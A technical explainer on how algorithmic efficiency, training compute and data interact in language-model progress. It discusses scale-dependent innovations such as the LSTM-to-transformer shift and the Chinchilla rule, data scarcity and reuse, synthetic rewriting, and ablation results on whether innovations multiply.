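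The residual can also overlap with the hardware factor. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was running at about 4× a year. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), suspects that this estimate includes some gains already counted in training compute. Suppose a laboratory buys more chips, and the difficulty of connecting them lowers the share of peak speed achieved from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then rewrite the software and get back to 60%. This 1.5-fold improvement is real, but training compute already includes it because the chips now perform more arithmetic. Counting it again as algorithmic efficiency would inflate effective compute. Byrnes has no experience of training language models and offers this only as a guess about what Amodei meant, but counting the gain twice would be an error whether or not Amodei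 did so.

### Dividing the credit

When gains multiply, each factor has a definite share of the total growth, measured in logarithms. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues extrapolate their trend to estimate that better algorithms multiplied effective compute by 22,000 from 2014 to 2023, while training compute grew about a millionfold. Those gains are 4.3 and 6 orders of magnitude, so algorithms account for 42% of the growth in effective compute. The researchers attribute a 7.2-fold gain (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7) to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which is about a fifth of the algorithmic total in logarithms. The 22,000 figure calls for caution because they did not directly observe a gain of even 10,000 anywhere in their data.

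Predicted performance is harder to divide because the fitted equation is not a simple product. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used Shapley values, a method from game theory that adds the factors one at a time, records how much each improves the result, and averages over every possible order. The four factors were more parameters, more data, and more efficient use of each. Between a 2012 network and GPT-3, the two kinds of scaling accounted for 81% of the predicted improvement and the two kinds of efficiency for 19%. Across the study's comparisons, the algorithmic share was generally between 5% and 40%.

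On a logarithmic scale of effective compute, the order in which the gains from compute and algorithms are counted matters only when the interaction term is not zero. Suppose a new method doubles efficiency at the old scale but improves it fiftyfold with 100 times the compute. Using both raises effective compute 5,000-fold, or 3.7 orders of magnitude. The extra compute alone adds 2 orders of magnitude and the method alone adds 0.3, so the interaction term is 1.4.

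| Order | Credit to compute | Credit to the method | Method's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute first | 2.0 | 1.7 | 46% |
| Method first | 3.4 | 0.3 | 8% |
| Shapley average | 2.7 | 1.0 | 27% |

Whichever change comes second gets the whole interaction term. The Shapley average gives half to each change because it weights both orders equally, which is a convention. Listing the 1.4 as a separate item belonging to both would fit the data equally well.

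Calculating any of these shares also requires knowing what the old method would have achieved with 100 times the compute. Nobody ran that experiment for historical language models, so Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues took the missing values from their fitted equation. If old methods scaled worse than that equation assumes, the shares are wrong.

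## Algorithms whose advantage grows with compute

At least one important old method, the LSTM, seems to have scaled worse than its replacement, the transformer. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained language models of both designs at many sizes and compared how quickly each improved with compute. An LSTM (long short-term memory) reads text one piece at a time and keeps what it has read in a memory of fixed size, while a transformer can look back at earlier pieces directly.

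The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute. The transformer needed about a sixth as much compute as the LSTM to reach modest performance, and about a twenty-sixth as much to reach better performance. A developer who switched from LSTMs to transformers and also bought more chips would therefore gain more than the product of the two separate gains. This is the best evidence so far of a positive interaction between hardware and algorithms, though it comes from very small models.

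### The scaling experiments

The transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had between 1.6 million and about 20 million. All were trained on web text, with 40 tokens (short pieces of text) per parameter. The final experiments took three days on eight Nvidia V100 chips.

For each design, the researchers took the lowest loss reached at each level of compute. They subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the loss that no model could avoid, and fitted a power law to the rest:

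L − 1.9 = K ÷ C^α

Here C is training compute, K is a constant and α measures how fast the avoidable loss falls as compute grows.

| Design | α | K |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 |
| Transformer with 2017-style components | 0.089 | 74.9 |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 |

The small difference between the exponents matters over large ranges of compute. Ten times the compute cuts the avoidable loss by 14% for the LSTM and by 19% for the modern transformer. On logarithmic axes both designs give straight lines, and the transformer's is steeper.

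The compute-equivalent gain of an innovation is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for the same performance. The transformer's gain over the LSTM rose from 6.28× at a loss of 5.3 to 26× at the better loss of 4.4. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat the gain as a function of compute instead of a single number. An algorithm is scale-dependent if its gain changes with compute.

Speech models had already shown a similar pattern. Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, found compute exponents of 0.167 for LSTMs and 0.197 for transformers. The LSTMs were better at small sizes, but the transformers improved faster and would eventually overtake them. The relative difference between those exponents is about half that in the text experiments.

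### Deriving the interaction

The two power laws determine how much more than the product a joint gain would be. A transformer trained with compute C matches an LSTM trained with compute C_L when their avoidable losses are equal:

39.7 ÷ C_L^0.067 = 86.2 ÷ C^0.093

Solving for C_L gives

C_L = constant × C^(0.093/0.067) = constant × C^1.39

With the LSTM as the reference algorithm, C_L is the transformer's effective compute. Dividing it by the actual compute C gives the transformer's algorithmic efficiency:

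algorithmic efficiency = constant × C^0.39

With these exponents, multiplying compute by k also multiplies efficiency by k^0.39. This multiplier is the interaction factor, the joint gain divided by the product of the separate gains. Its logarithm is the interaction term defined earlier. If the two exponents were equal, the power of C would be zero and efficiency would be the same at every scale.

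Suppose that switching to the transformer multiplies a developer's effective compute by 10 at its present budget, and that the developer can also get ten times the compute. With ten times the compute, the transformer's gain is 24.4× instead of 10×, so the joint gain is 244×. The product of the two separate gains is only 100×, so the interaction factor is 2.4.

The numbers for the same four models change when the transformer is the reference. Increasing an LSTM's compute tenfold is then equivalent to increasing a transformer's compute by a factor of only 10^(0.067/0.093), or 5.25.

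| | LSTM as reference | Transformer as reference |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, present compute | 1 | 1 |
| LSTM, ten times the compute | 10 | 5.25 |
| Transformer, present compute | 10 | 5.25 |
| Transformer, ten times the compute | 244 | 52.5 |
| Product of the separate gains | 100 | 27.6 |
| Interaction factor | 2.4 | 1.9 |

The size of the interaction thus depends on the reference algorithm, but its share of the total stays the same, at least for power laws like these. With the LSTM as reference, the interaction term is 0.39 out of 2.39 orders of magnitude, or 16%. Changing the reference shrinks every logarithm in the calculation by the same proportion, so the share is still 16%.

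An interaction of this size has a modest effect, accounting for less than a sixth of the logarithmic gain in the example. Ordinary multiplication accounts for the rest. The interaction's share is larger for larger increases in compute. A thousandfold increase would give an interaction factor of about 15, and the interaction would make up 23% of the logarithmic gain.

### A rule of thumb that gets worse with scale

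The second scale-dependent change is in how developers divide compute between model size and training data, not in network design. A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, recommended putting most of any extra compute into larger models. Under this rule, ten times the compute means 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the data.

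In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate, a rule now named after their model Chinchilla. Later studies traced Kaplan's earlier mistake partly to the small size of his models and partly to technical choices such as not counting some parameters.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of the mistake instead of measuring it. They assumed that the Chinchilla formula for loss is correct and used it to predict the loss under each rule. At 10²³ FLOP, their version of Kaplan's rule gives a model of about 220 billion parameters trained on 75 billion tokens. Their version of the Chinchilla rule gives about 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens. Putting different amounts of compute into their formula gives the following gains from switching rules:

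| Training compute under Kaplan's rule (FLOP) | Gain from switching to the Chinchilla rule |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 2.6× |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0× |
| 10²¹ | 1.8× |
| 10²³ | 7.3× |
| 10²⁴ | 18× |

The two rules nearly agree around 10¹⁹ FLOP. The gain shrinks as compute rises toward that point, so the interaction is negative, and grows beyond it as the rules diverge, so the interaction becomes positive. Going from 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP gives an interaction factor of 2.4, measured in compute used under the Chinchilla rule. An algorithm's advantage therefore doesn't always grow with compute, and a single exponent can't describe this case.

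The calculation also assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule before 2022. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up by one of the paper's authors, notes that developers may have trained older models much less efficiently than that. GPT-2, for example, seems to have been trained on the same text many times. In that case, the historical gain from better use of data was larger than the table suggests.

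### The extrapolated total

To reconstruct the history of language models, Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the largest training runs of 2023. They also included a factor of 2 from other studies for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. The revised total is a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency relative to the LSTM. The two scale-dependent changes, the move from LSTMs to transformers and the switch to the Chinchilla rule, account for 88% of the gain, measured in logarithms. All the other changes together contribute a factor of only about 2.7.

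The total has changed with the fits. The abstract that Gundlach and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 still gives 6,930×, with close to 90% from scale-dependent innovations. Both that total and the revised one are below the 22,000-fold gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues extrapolated from historical models. If the 22,000 figure is right, the revised total leaves a factor of about 6.5 for better data, better ways of dividing text into tokens and innovations that the experiments did not cover.

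If the account is broadly correct, much of what looked like a steady flow of inventions was a few inventions becoming more valuable as training runs grew. Using the paper's earlier figures, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) reports that efficiency rose 21,400-fold at the compute frontier between 2017 and 2025, but only 155-fold at a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP. About half of the frontier gain, in orders of magnitude, therefore depended on the growth in compute.

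The 155-fold gain is harder to turn into a yearly rate. Forethought spreads it over the eight years from 2017, which gives a doubling time of about 13 months, or 1.9× a year. The follow-up by the paper's author spreads the same gain over 2012 to 2023 and gets 1.58× a year. Most of the gain came from a single event, the arrival of the transformer, so the rate depends heavily on how many years around it are counted.

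### Progress relative to what?

Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which a laboratory trains a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers, using more compute each year and changing nothing else. The models' efficiency grows 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at 2× relative to an ordinary transformer without experts.

Both figures are correct. The 63% is based on how much more compute an LSTM would need to keep up, which grows because LSTMs fall further behind at larger scales. It would mislead someone who wants to know whether researchers are finding better algorithms. The 0% is based on the advantage over a more recent method, so it would mislead someone who wants to know what would have happened without the transformer.

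The apparent growth also depends on how fast developers increase training compute. With the exponents above, apparent growth of 63% a year corresponds to training compute growing about 3.5-fold a year. If compute grew fivefold a year, the recent rate for frontier language models, an unchanged transformer design would appear to improve by 87% a year relative to the LSTM.

Forecasts that add separate growth rates for compute and algorithms may work well while both continue at their historical pace. But if compute growth slows, measured growth in algorithmic efficiency should slow too, even if researchers are as inventive as before.

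### Improvements that leave the slope alone

Most of the innovations in the experiments were not scale-dependent. Gundlach and colleagues built an old-fashioned transformer by undoing four changes made since 2017, including changes to how the network tracks word order and keeps its internal values in a stable range. Its exponent was 0.089, against 0.093 for the modern version. With those two exponents, ten times the compute gives an interaction factor of only about 1.1, compared with 2.4 for the LSTM and the transformer. For these changes as a group, multiplying the gain from methods by the gain from compute is a good approximation. (Whether the four changes multiply with one another is a separate question.)

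The researchers found a similar result for optimizers, the procedures that adjust a network's parameters during training. Replacing simple gradient descent with the newer AdamW gave a gain of a little under 2×, which changed little with scale.

The follow-up looks for the same pattern in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a model about the size of GPT-2 to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. The winning techniques gave similar gains at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, though slightly larger at the smaller size. Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, has said that some of the tricks are unlikely to scale. The similar gains at the two sizes support the product rule for small refinements, but they have little bearing on changes like the one from LSTMs to transformers, because every entry starts from a transformer.

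Engineering limits can also make an algorithm's advantage depend on scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* contrasts layer normalization, which has helped models of many sizes, with multi-query attention, which saves memory. Multi-query attention brought little benefit to the small models on which researchers first tested it in 2019, because they had enough memory without it. It became important for larger models, which ran short of memory. Better memory chips could reduce its value, which comes from a hardware constraint that tightens as models grow.

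Mixture-of-experts may also be a scale-dependent change. Gundlach and colleagues give it a constant factor of 2, but Forethought points to two scaling studies that estimate larger gains that grow with compute, one of 7× at 10²² FLOP and the other of 20× at 10²⁰. The studies' estimates of how fast the gain grows differ, but if either is right, the 0% growth in the example above is too low, and Gundlach and colleagues understate the contribution of scale-dependent methods.

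### How far the evidence reaches

The experiments are far smaller than the models they are meant to explain. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho calls the extrapolation heroic because it runs about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiments. Ho also notes that scale dependence might itself change with scale.

The LSTM line has to be extrapolated by much more than five orders of magnitude. On the fitted lines, a transformer trained with 10²² FLOP has an advantage of roughly 3,200×, so an LSTM would need about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match it. Judging from its size and training length, the largest LSTM in the revised study used only about 10¹⁷ FLOP, more than eight orders of magnitude less. A real LSTM might stop improving long before 10²⁵ FLOP, in which case no amount of compute would let it match the transformer, and the efficiency gain would have no finite value.

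Even the measured 26× seems to depend on some extrapolation, because the fitted line implies that an LSTM needs about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to reach a loss of 4.4. Where the LSTM runs overlap with the range used for the fit, from 10¹⁶ to roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP, the lines imply that the transformer's advantage rises from about 7× to 14×. That still supports an interaction, but over only one order of magnitude of compute.

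The total is very sensitive to the difference between the exponents, which Gundlach and colleagues increased and decreased by 25%. When they kept the predicted loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed and changed only the slope beyond it, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. When they kept the constant K fixed instead, it ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×. The second range is less informative because changing the exponent with K fixed also makes the line miss the measured losses. In both tests, the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain.

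The uncertainty is much smaller for a tenfold increase in compute. Changing the gap by 25% in either direction while leaving the LSTM's exponent at 0.067 moves the interaction factor from 2.4 to between about 2.0 and 3.1. So the experiments are a better guide to the effect of the next tenfold increase near the tested scales than to the historical total.

#### Was the LSTM good enough?

Researchers today have far more experience with transformers than with LSTMs, so a poorly tuned LSTM could make the transformer look better than it is. To guard against this, Gundlach and colleagues tried eight learning rates at each of eleven sizes for every design. They removed dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and this lowered the loss of one LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. They also tested LSTMs with two layers, which did worse than those with one.

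This rules out some obvious mistakes, but not all. Most of the LSTM's other settings came from a 2017 recipe for a single 10-million-parameter model. Training passed the LSTM's error signal back through only 32 tokens at a time, while the transformer worked with sequences of 128. Better settings at larger sizes might have made the LSTM's line steeper. In other research, the speech experiments also found a steeper slope for transformers, but a 2022 study by Bansal and colleagues, cited in the paper, found little difference between transformers and mixed LSTM-transformer designs, though it measured improvement with data rather than compute.

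*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary transformers with the xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM that can process text in parallel during training. The 672 training runs ranged from 2.8 × 10¹⁸ to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP, with models of up to 7 billion parameters. For the same compute, the xLSTM reached a lower loss than the transformer throughout that range.

This does not contradict the historical result, since laboratories in 2017 did not have the xLSTM. But it means that the transformer's growing advantage is over the LSTMs of that time, not over every network that reads text in sequence, and that it would have no advantage over the xLSTM.

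#### Data, post-training and larger tests

The experiments use one dataset and measure only how well models predict text. They don't test the effects of better data or post-training, which may be among the largest sources of recent progress. Ho notes that AI capabilities improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute. Better data might explain that improvement, but methods that become more valuable with scale can't.

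Dwarkesh's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, tested the effect of data directly and at a somewhat larger scale. It combined model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At that scale, better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better model recipes improved it 3.7-fold. The comparison does not repeat the LSTM experiment because it begins with GPT-2, a transformer. It also does not show whether either gain grows with compute.

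The gain from better data may shrink as compute grows (a negative interaction), while the gain from better model recipes may increase (a positive interaction). Small models have little capacity, so they benefit from carefully selected text. Larger models can learn from lower-quality text and need much more text, so strict filtering may hurt them more than it helps. Forethought cites one study which found that, with enough compute, the best policy was not to filter at all. Many improvements to model recipes, by contrast, prevent failures that occur only in large training runs.

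The evidence on post-training is weaker still. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, works only if the model sometimes gets the answer right, so it probably helps larger models more. Forethought considers this likely but says that no study cleanly estimates the gain at different levels of compute.

### Methods that wait for compute

Taken to an extreme, scale dependence would make better methods useless until a developer had enough compute to use them. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, set out this possibility alongside the standard model. In their notation, T is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency and C is an index of capability, which plays the role of effective compute here. The standard model is

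C = A · T

and the extreme alternative is

C = min(A, T) · T

where min(A, T) means whichever of the two is smaller. If A is smaller than T, the alternative gives the same result as the standard model. Once A reaches T, further improvements in methods do nothing, and capability stays at T² until compute grows.

Three invented starting points show what this means for releasing two tenfold overhangs at once:

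| Starting point | Gain from methods alone | Gain from compute alone | Joint gain | Interaction factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute far ahead (A = 1, T = 100) | 10× | 10× | 100× | 1 |
| Evenly matched (A = 1, T = 1) | 1× | 10× | 100× | 10 |
| Methods far ahead (A = 100, T = 1) | 1× | 100× | 100× | 1 |

The joint gain is 100× in every case, as the standard model also predicts, and only the separate gains differ. From the evenly matched start, the interaction factor is 10 because better methods alone achieve nothing. When methods are already far ahead, ten times the compute alone brings a 100× gain, since it also lets the developer use existing methods that needed more compute.

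Nobody has shown that real algorithms follow the extreme model. The fitted power laws describe a milder pattern, in which the transformer already helps at small scales and helps more at large ones. Cunningham and colleagues write that the experiments show "conclusively" that the standard model is wrong. The models tested were too small to support so strong a claim, though it is reasonable to doubt that A is the same at every scale.

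This doubt affects the residual estimates described earlier, because they apply the measured effect of compute to algorithms as well. Cunningham and colleagues explain that this shortcut fails if algorithms help more at larger scales, because studies that vary compute while holding methods fixed measure only the effect of compute.

They also offer a different explanation for the historical pattern. Laboratories may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because the laboratories themselves were scaling up. A laboratory with little compute has no reason to look for a method that helps only in enormous training runs, and could not test one. If compute stopped growing, researchers might turn to methods that make better use of small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. Progress at a fixed scale could then be faster than history suggests, which matters for whether AI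 could speed up its own development without more chips.

Forethought adds that larger experiments make scale-dependent methods easier to notice. Even a badly built transformer would clearly beat an LSTM at today's scale, but at a small scale, good tuning of the LSTM might mask the transformer's advantage. More compute may therefore both help researchers discover such methods and make them more valuable.

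Historical data can't easily separate these explanations, because compute kept growing throughout the period. The NanoGPT speedrun is a small example of research aimed at a fixed target. The follow-up estimates that efficiency at that scale, with the data held fixed, rose about 1.6-fold a year between 2019 and 2026. Researchers can evidently make progress without larger models, but the speedrun has not yet produced an advance comparable to the move from LSTMs to transformers.

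## Why data and model size do not simply multiply

The effective-compute identity counts the amount of data under training compute and its quality under algorithmic efficiency, but it has no term for how much data is available. Anyone who uses the identity to forecast capability assumes that a developer with ten times the compute can also find enough text to use that compute well.

### Two errors that add

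Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models and fitted the scaling law described earlier, now known as the Chinchilla law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

As before, N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and E the loss that no model can avoid. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of data. Increasing N or D reduces only the corresponding term.

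Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found mistakes in the original fit and re-estimated its constants, putting α at 0.348 and β at 0.366. With these constants, Chinchilla, the model Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their rule, has a parameter term of about 0.08 and a data term of about 0.075. It has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Gopher, an earlier and less balanced model, used a similar amount of compute on 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion tokens, which gives terms of 0.05 and 0.13. By the same equation, a balanced model could match Gopher with about half the compute.

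Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D FLOP, so many combinations of N and D use the same compute but can have quite different losses. Compute is a good summary of N and D only if developers keep the ratio between them close to the best one. This is fairly easy while data is plentiful, because α and β are nearly equal and the best ratio therefore hardly changes with scale. The best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, and with the new exponents a thousandfold increase in compute lowers it by only 16%.

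### A worked example

The following illustration uses round numbers. Set both exponents to 1/3, choose units in which the developer's present model has N = D = 1, and ignore E:

excess loss = N^(−1/3) + D^(−1/3)

The excess loss starts at 2. If compute grows by a factor of C, and parameters and data grow equally, each grows by a factor of √C and the excess loss falls to 2 × C^(−1/6). Reaching an excess loss of x this way therefore takes (2/x)⁶ times the original compute.

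| Change | Excess loss | Balanced compute it is worth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1× |
| Eight times the parameters | 1.5 | 5.6× |
| Eight times the data | 1.5 | 5.6× |
| Both | 1 | 64× |
| Unlimited parameters, same data | 1 | 64× |

The separate gains from data and model size multiply to about 32×, but the combined gain is 64×, so the interaction factor is 2. Even an infinitely large model trained on the original data would only match one with eight times the parameters and eight times the data.

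Each change lowers the loss by half a unit and both together lower it by one, so their effects on loss add. The interaction appears when the loss is converted into compute, because each further reduction takes a larger multiple of compute than the last. Going from a loss of 2 to 1.5 takes 5.6 times the compute, and going from 1.5 to 1 takes another 11.4 times.

The interaction is larger when changing parameters or data alone would leave the two further out of balance. Doubling both gives an interaction factor of 1.08, while increasing both a thousandfold gives about 770.

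The usual accounting identity already records the full 64× gain from using eight times the parameters and eight times the data, because the two changes together take 64 times the FLOP. It overstates the gain when only one of them increases. Either change alone takes eight times the FLOP, so the identity records 8×, but the developer gains only 5.6×.

#### Idle chips and unused text

Suppose a developer with overhangs has enough spare chips for 64 times the compute and enough spare text for eight times the data, and can choose the size of the model. With only the new chips, the developer has to make the model 64 times larger to use the compute, which lowers the excess loss to 1.25, a gain of about 17×. The new text alone brings no gain, because model size and data are already in balance and training on more text would require a smaller model. Using both brings a gain of 64×, which is 3.8 times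 the product of the separate gains.

Releasing a data overhang and a hardware overhang together can yield more than the product of their separate gains, because each removes the other's bottleneck. But a forecast that multiplies compute by algorithmic efficiency already includes the 64×. It overestimates the gain from the chips alone, and adding a bonus for the data would count the data twice.

#### How strong is the interaction?

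The Chinchilla law is an approximation. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues found in *Skaling* (2026) that it makes systematic errors when parameters and data are far out of balance. They raised the sum of the law's parameter and data terms to a power k, so that the effect of each on the loss depends on the other. On their two main sets of training runs, k was between 0.31 and 0.45, and the new form cut prediction errors by a factor of 1.5 to 3. On the original Chinchilla measurements, k was much closer to 1, the value at which the two laws are the same.

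Raising the sum to a power changes the loss but not which combinations of parameters and data give the same loss. The effective-compute calculation therefore depends only on the exponents inside the sum. These were 0.32 and 0.39 in one set of runs, close to the worked example, and 0.73 and 0.63 in the other. With both exponents set to 0.68, the average of the second pair, multiplying parameters alone by eight would multiply effective compute by 4.0 instead of 5.6, and the interaction factor would be 3.9 instead of 2. The effect has the same direction in every fit, but its size is uncertain.

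### How scarce is text?

Keeping data and model size in balance gets harder as training runs grow. If compute grows fivefold a year, a developer who scales both equally needs about 2.2 times as much data each year. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the amount of text on the web grows by only 3% a year.

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the stock of usable public text written by people at around 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and repetition. Epoch AI, which published the estimate, gives a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to be using the whole stock sometime between 2026 and 2032.

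At 20 tokens per parameter, training on 300 trillion tokens would take about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. But developers often train smaller models on much more text per parameter, because small models are cheaper to run. At 2,000 tokens per parameter, a ratio Kim and colleagues mention, 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would be enough. The data limit is also closer in some languages than in others. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content. Beijing plans to build national AI datasets by 2028.

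Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that data shortages are already somewhat reducing the gains from larger pre-training runs. In its account, AI progress in 2025 was slower than it would have been with more high-quality web text, but new techniques such as reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace. It also distinguishes the quantity of data from its coverage. A developer may have plenty of code but little that demonstrates good research judgement, and more code of the same kind would not help.

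#### Reading the same text again

A developer who runs out of new text can train on the old text again. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) compared repeated data with fresh data in models of 23 million to 361 million parameters. Tokens in a second pass were worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as fresh ones. When models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, the average value of repeated tokens fell to half after four or five passes. At 300 tokens per parameter, this took about ten passes.

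Repeating the training text makes extra compute more useful on its own, so it weakens the interaction. In the example above, the developer with 64 times the compute and no new text could make the model 16 times larger and train on the text four times. Chai and Xiong's formula implies that the repeated tokens would be worth about half as much as fresh ones. The compute alone would then be worth about 30× instead of 17×, and the interaction factor would fall from 3.8 to 2.1.

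Adding compute to a fixed dataset helps only up to a point. With 500 million unique tokens, Chai and Xiong's fitted equations give the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes over the data. Beyond that, within the range they studied, more compute makes the model worse however the developer divides it between parameters and passes.

Better methods can raise that limit. Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens with no limit on compute. With standard training, the loss eventually rose, as it did in Chai and Xiong's experiments, which used one training recipe throughout. Kim and colleagues then increased weight decay, a setting that keeps a network's adjustable numbers small, to as much as 30 times its usual value. The loss now fell steadily as models grew, towards an estimated floor of 3.43. Averaging the predictions of many separately trained models lowered the floor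 to 3.27. They estimate that their best combination of techniques would match the standard recipe with 5.17 times less data, even if the standard recipe had unlimited compute. The Chinchilla law predicts such a floor when parameters are unlimited and data is fixed, but the floor's height depends on the algorithm.

#### Rewriting it

Developers also use language models to rewrite existing documents, for example as tutorials or lists of questions and answers. This is now common. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) cites one project that rephrased two trillion tokens.

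Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, tested whether rewriting helps when natural text is scarce. They started with five billion tokens of text and trained a rewriter, the same size as the final model, only on that text and 1,000 example rewrites from a stronger model. Mixtures of original and rewritten text beat the best run on original text alone at every size tested, up to 3 billion parameters. For the largest model, the best share of rewrites in the mixture rose from 13% to 71% as the compute budget grew eightfold. A developer can therefore turn some spare compute into useful data.

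It is unclear whether paraphrased data still helps larger models. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) converts repeated and paraphrased tokens into equivalent amounts of fresh data, and finds that the total levels off. Roberts and colleagues report that this work projects no benefit from paraphrasing beyond 7 billion parameters. But when they trained a 22-billion-parameter model with 32% rewritten text, its average prediction error was 0.983 bits per byte, compared with 1.061 for natural text alone.

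That is a real gain, but this larger test had plenty of natural text and used an outside rewriter whose training data covered code much better. About a third of the average improvement came from one of the 16 test sources, a collection of programming languages. So some of the gain probably came from knowledge in the rewriter's data, which a developer who had already used all the available text could not get this way.

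### Is algorithmic progress mostly better data?

The usual estimates of algorithmic efficiency include any improvement in data quality, so a forecaster who multiplies by a separate factor for better data may count it twice. Suppose efficiency grows 3× a year and two thirds of that growth, measured in logarithms, comes from better data. Data then contributes 2.1× a year and methods 1.4×. Multiplying the full 3× by another 2.1× for data would give 6.2× a year, and after four years the forecast would be about 19 times too high. The same error can occur with overhangs. If unused methods offer a 5× gain and unused data a 2× gain, the combined gain is 10× only if the 5× was measured with the data held fixed.

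How much this matters depends on how large data's share is. Anson Ho of Epoch AI credits the researcher Beren Millidge with the best argument for a large share, which is that developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about. They also spend heavily on this text. Surge AI, which sells training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion. As a plausibility check, Ho compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later. If progress ran at 10× a year, the two would differ a millionfold in efficiency, yet their designs are not that different.

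The Dwarkesh experiments mentioned earlier are consistent with this. Between 2019 and 2025, they found gains of 12× from data and 3.7× from model recipes, which makes data's share about two thirds on a log scale. Multiplied together, the two gains would be 44×. But using the newest recipe and the newest data together improved efficiency by only 1.57× a year, or about 15× over the six years, a third of that product. This suggests that the two gains overlap.

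The article nevertheless concludes that the model and data improvements are mostly independent, because adding a model effect and a data effect explained 88% of the variation in test scores. This is weak evidence that the gains multiply. The analysis used scores instead of compute, with one training run per combination, and an additive formula can fit most combinations well but miss those where both improvements are largest. The 15× is also uncertain, since benchmark scores at this scale are noisy. Still, it measures the joint gain more directly than multiplying 12 by 3.7, which gives about 44×, and using that larger figure requires an explanation of why the measured gain was so much lower.

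Some evidence also counts against giving data most of the credit. Ho notes that some studies still find very fast progress after trying to exclude distilled models and synthetic data, and is not convinced that better data can account for all of it. Gundlach and colleagues found large gains from the transformer while training every model on the same dataset, so better data cannot explain those gains. The Dwarkesh experiments were also too small to measure the benefit of model improvements that prevent failures in very large training runs.

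The share of gains credited to data also depends on the test. In the Dwarkesh experiments, models trained on the Pile, a 2020 dataset that includes scientific papers, patents and legal opinions, did worse than models trained on the web pages used in 2019. The benchmark consisted mostly of fairly easy multiple-choice questions in English, and patents and legal opinions probably don't help much with those. The models trained on the Pile might have done better on a test of legal or scientific knowledge.

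## Whether separate innovations multiply with one another

Algorithmic efficiency combines the gains from many innovations. Forecasters usually assume that these gains multiply. Gundlach and colleagues tested this on the changes that separate a modern transformer from an LSTM, and the joint gains fell well short of the products:

| Changes | Product of separate gains | Measured joint gain |
|---|---|---|
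| Four changes to the transformer since 2017 | 3.55× | 1.33× |
| All changes since the LSTM | 21.7× | 7.9× |

The researchers call algorithmic improvements "sub-multiplicative". Because of how they ran the test, the shortfall may mean that the innovations work better together, although the term suggests that they interfere with each other.

### The ablation experiments

An ablation removes one component from a working system to measure how much it contributed. Gundlach and colleagues started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters and trained it on 20 tokens per parameter. They swapped in one older component at a time, tried at least three learning rates, and compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach. A modern transformer needs only about 10¹⁵ FLOP to reach that loss.

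| Modern component | Older component | Separate gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each attention step | Normalization after it | 1.87× |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm, a simpler form of normalization | Layer normalization | 1.09× |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Inverse square-root schedule | under 1.05× |

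The first four gains multiply to about 3.4×, and a gain of about 3% from the schedule would bring the product to the predicted 3.55×. (The researchers count the two normalization changes as one, so the paper lists four changes and the table lists five.) To measure the joint gain, they compared the modern transformer with the "retro" one from their scaling experiments, which has all the old components at once.

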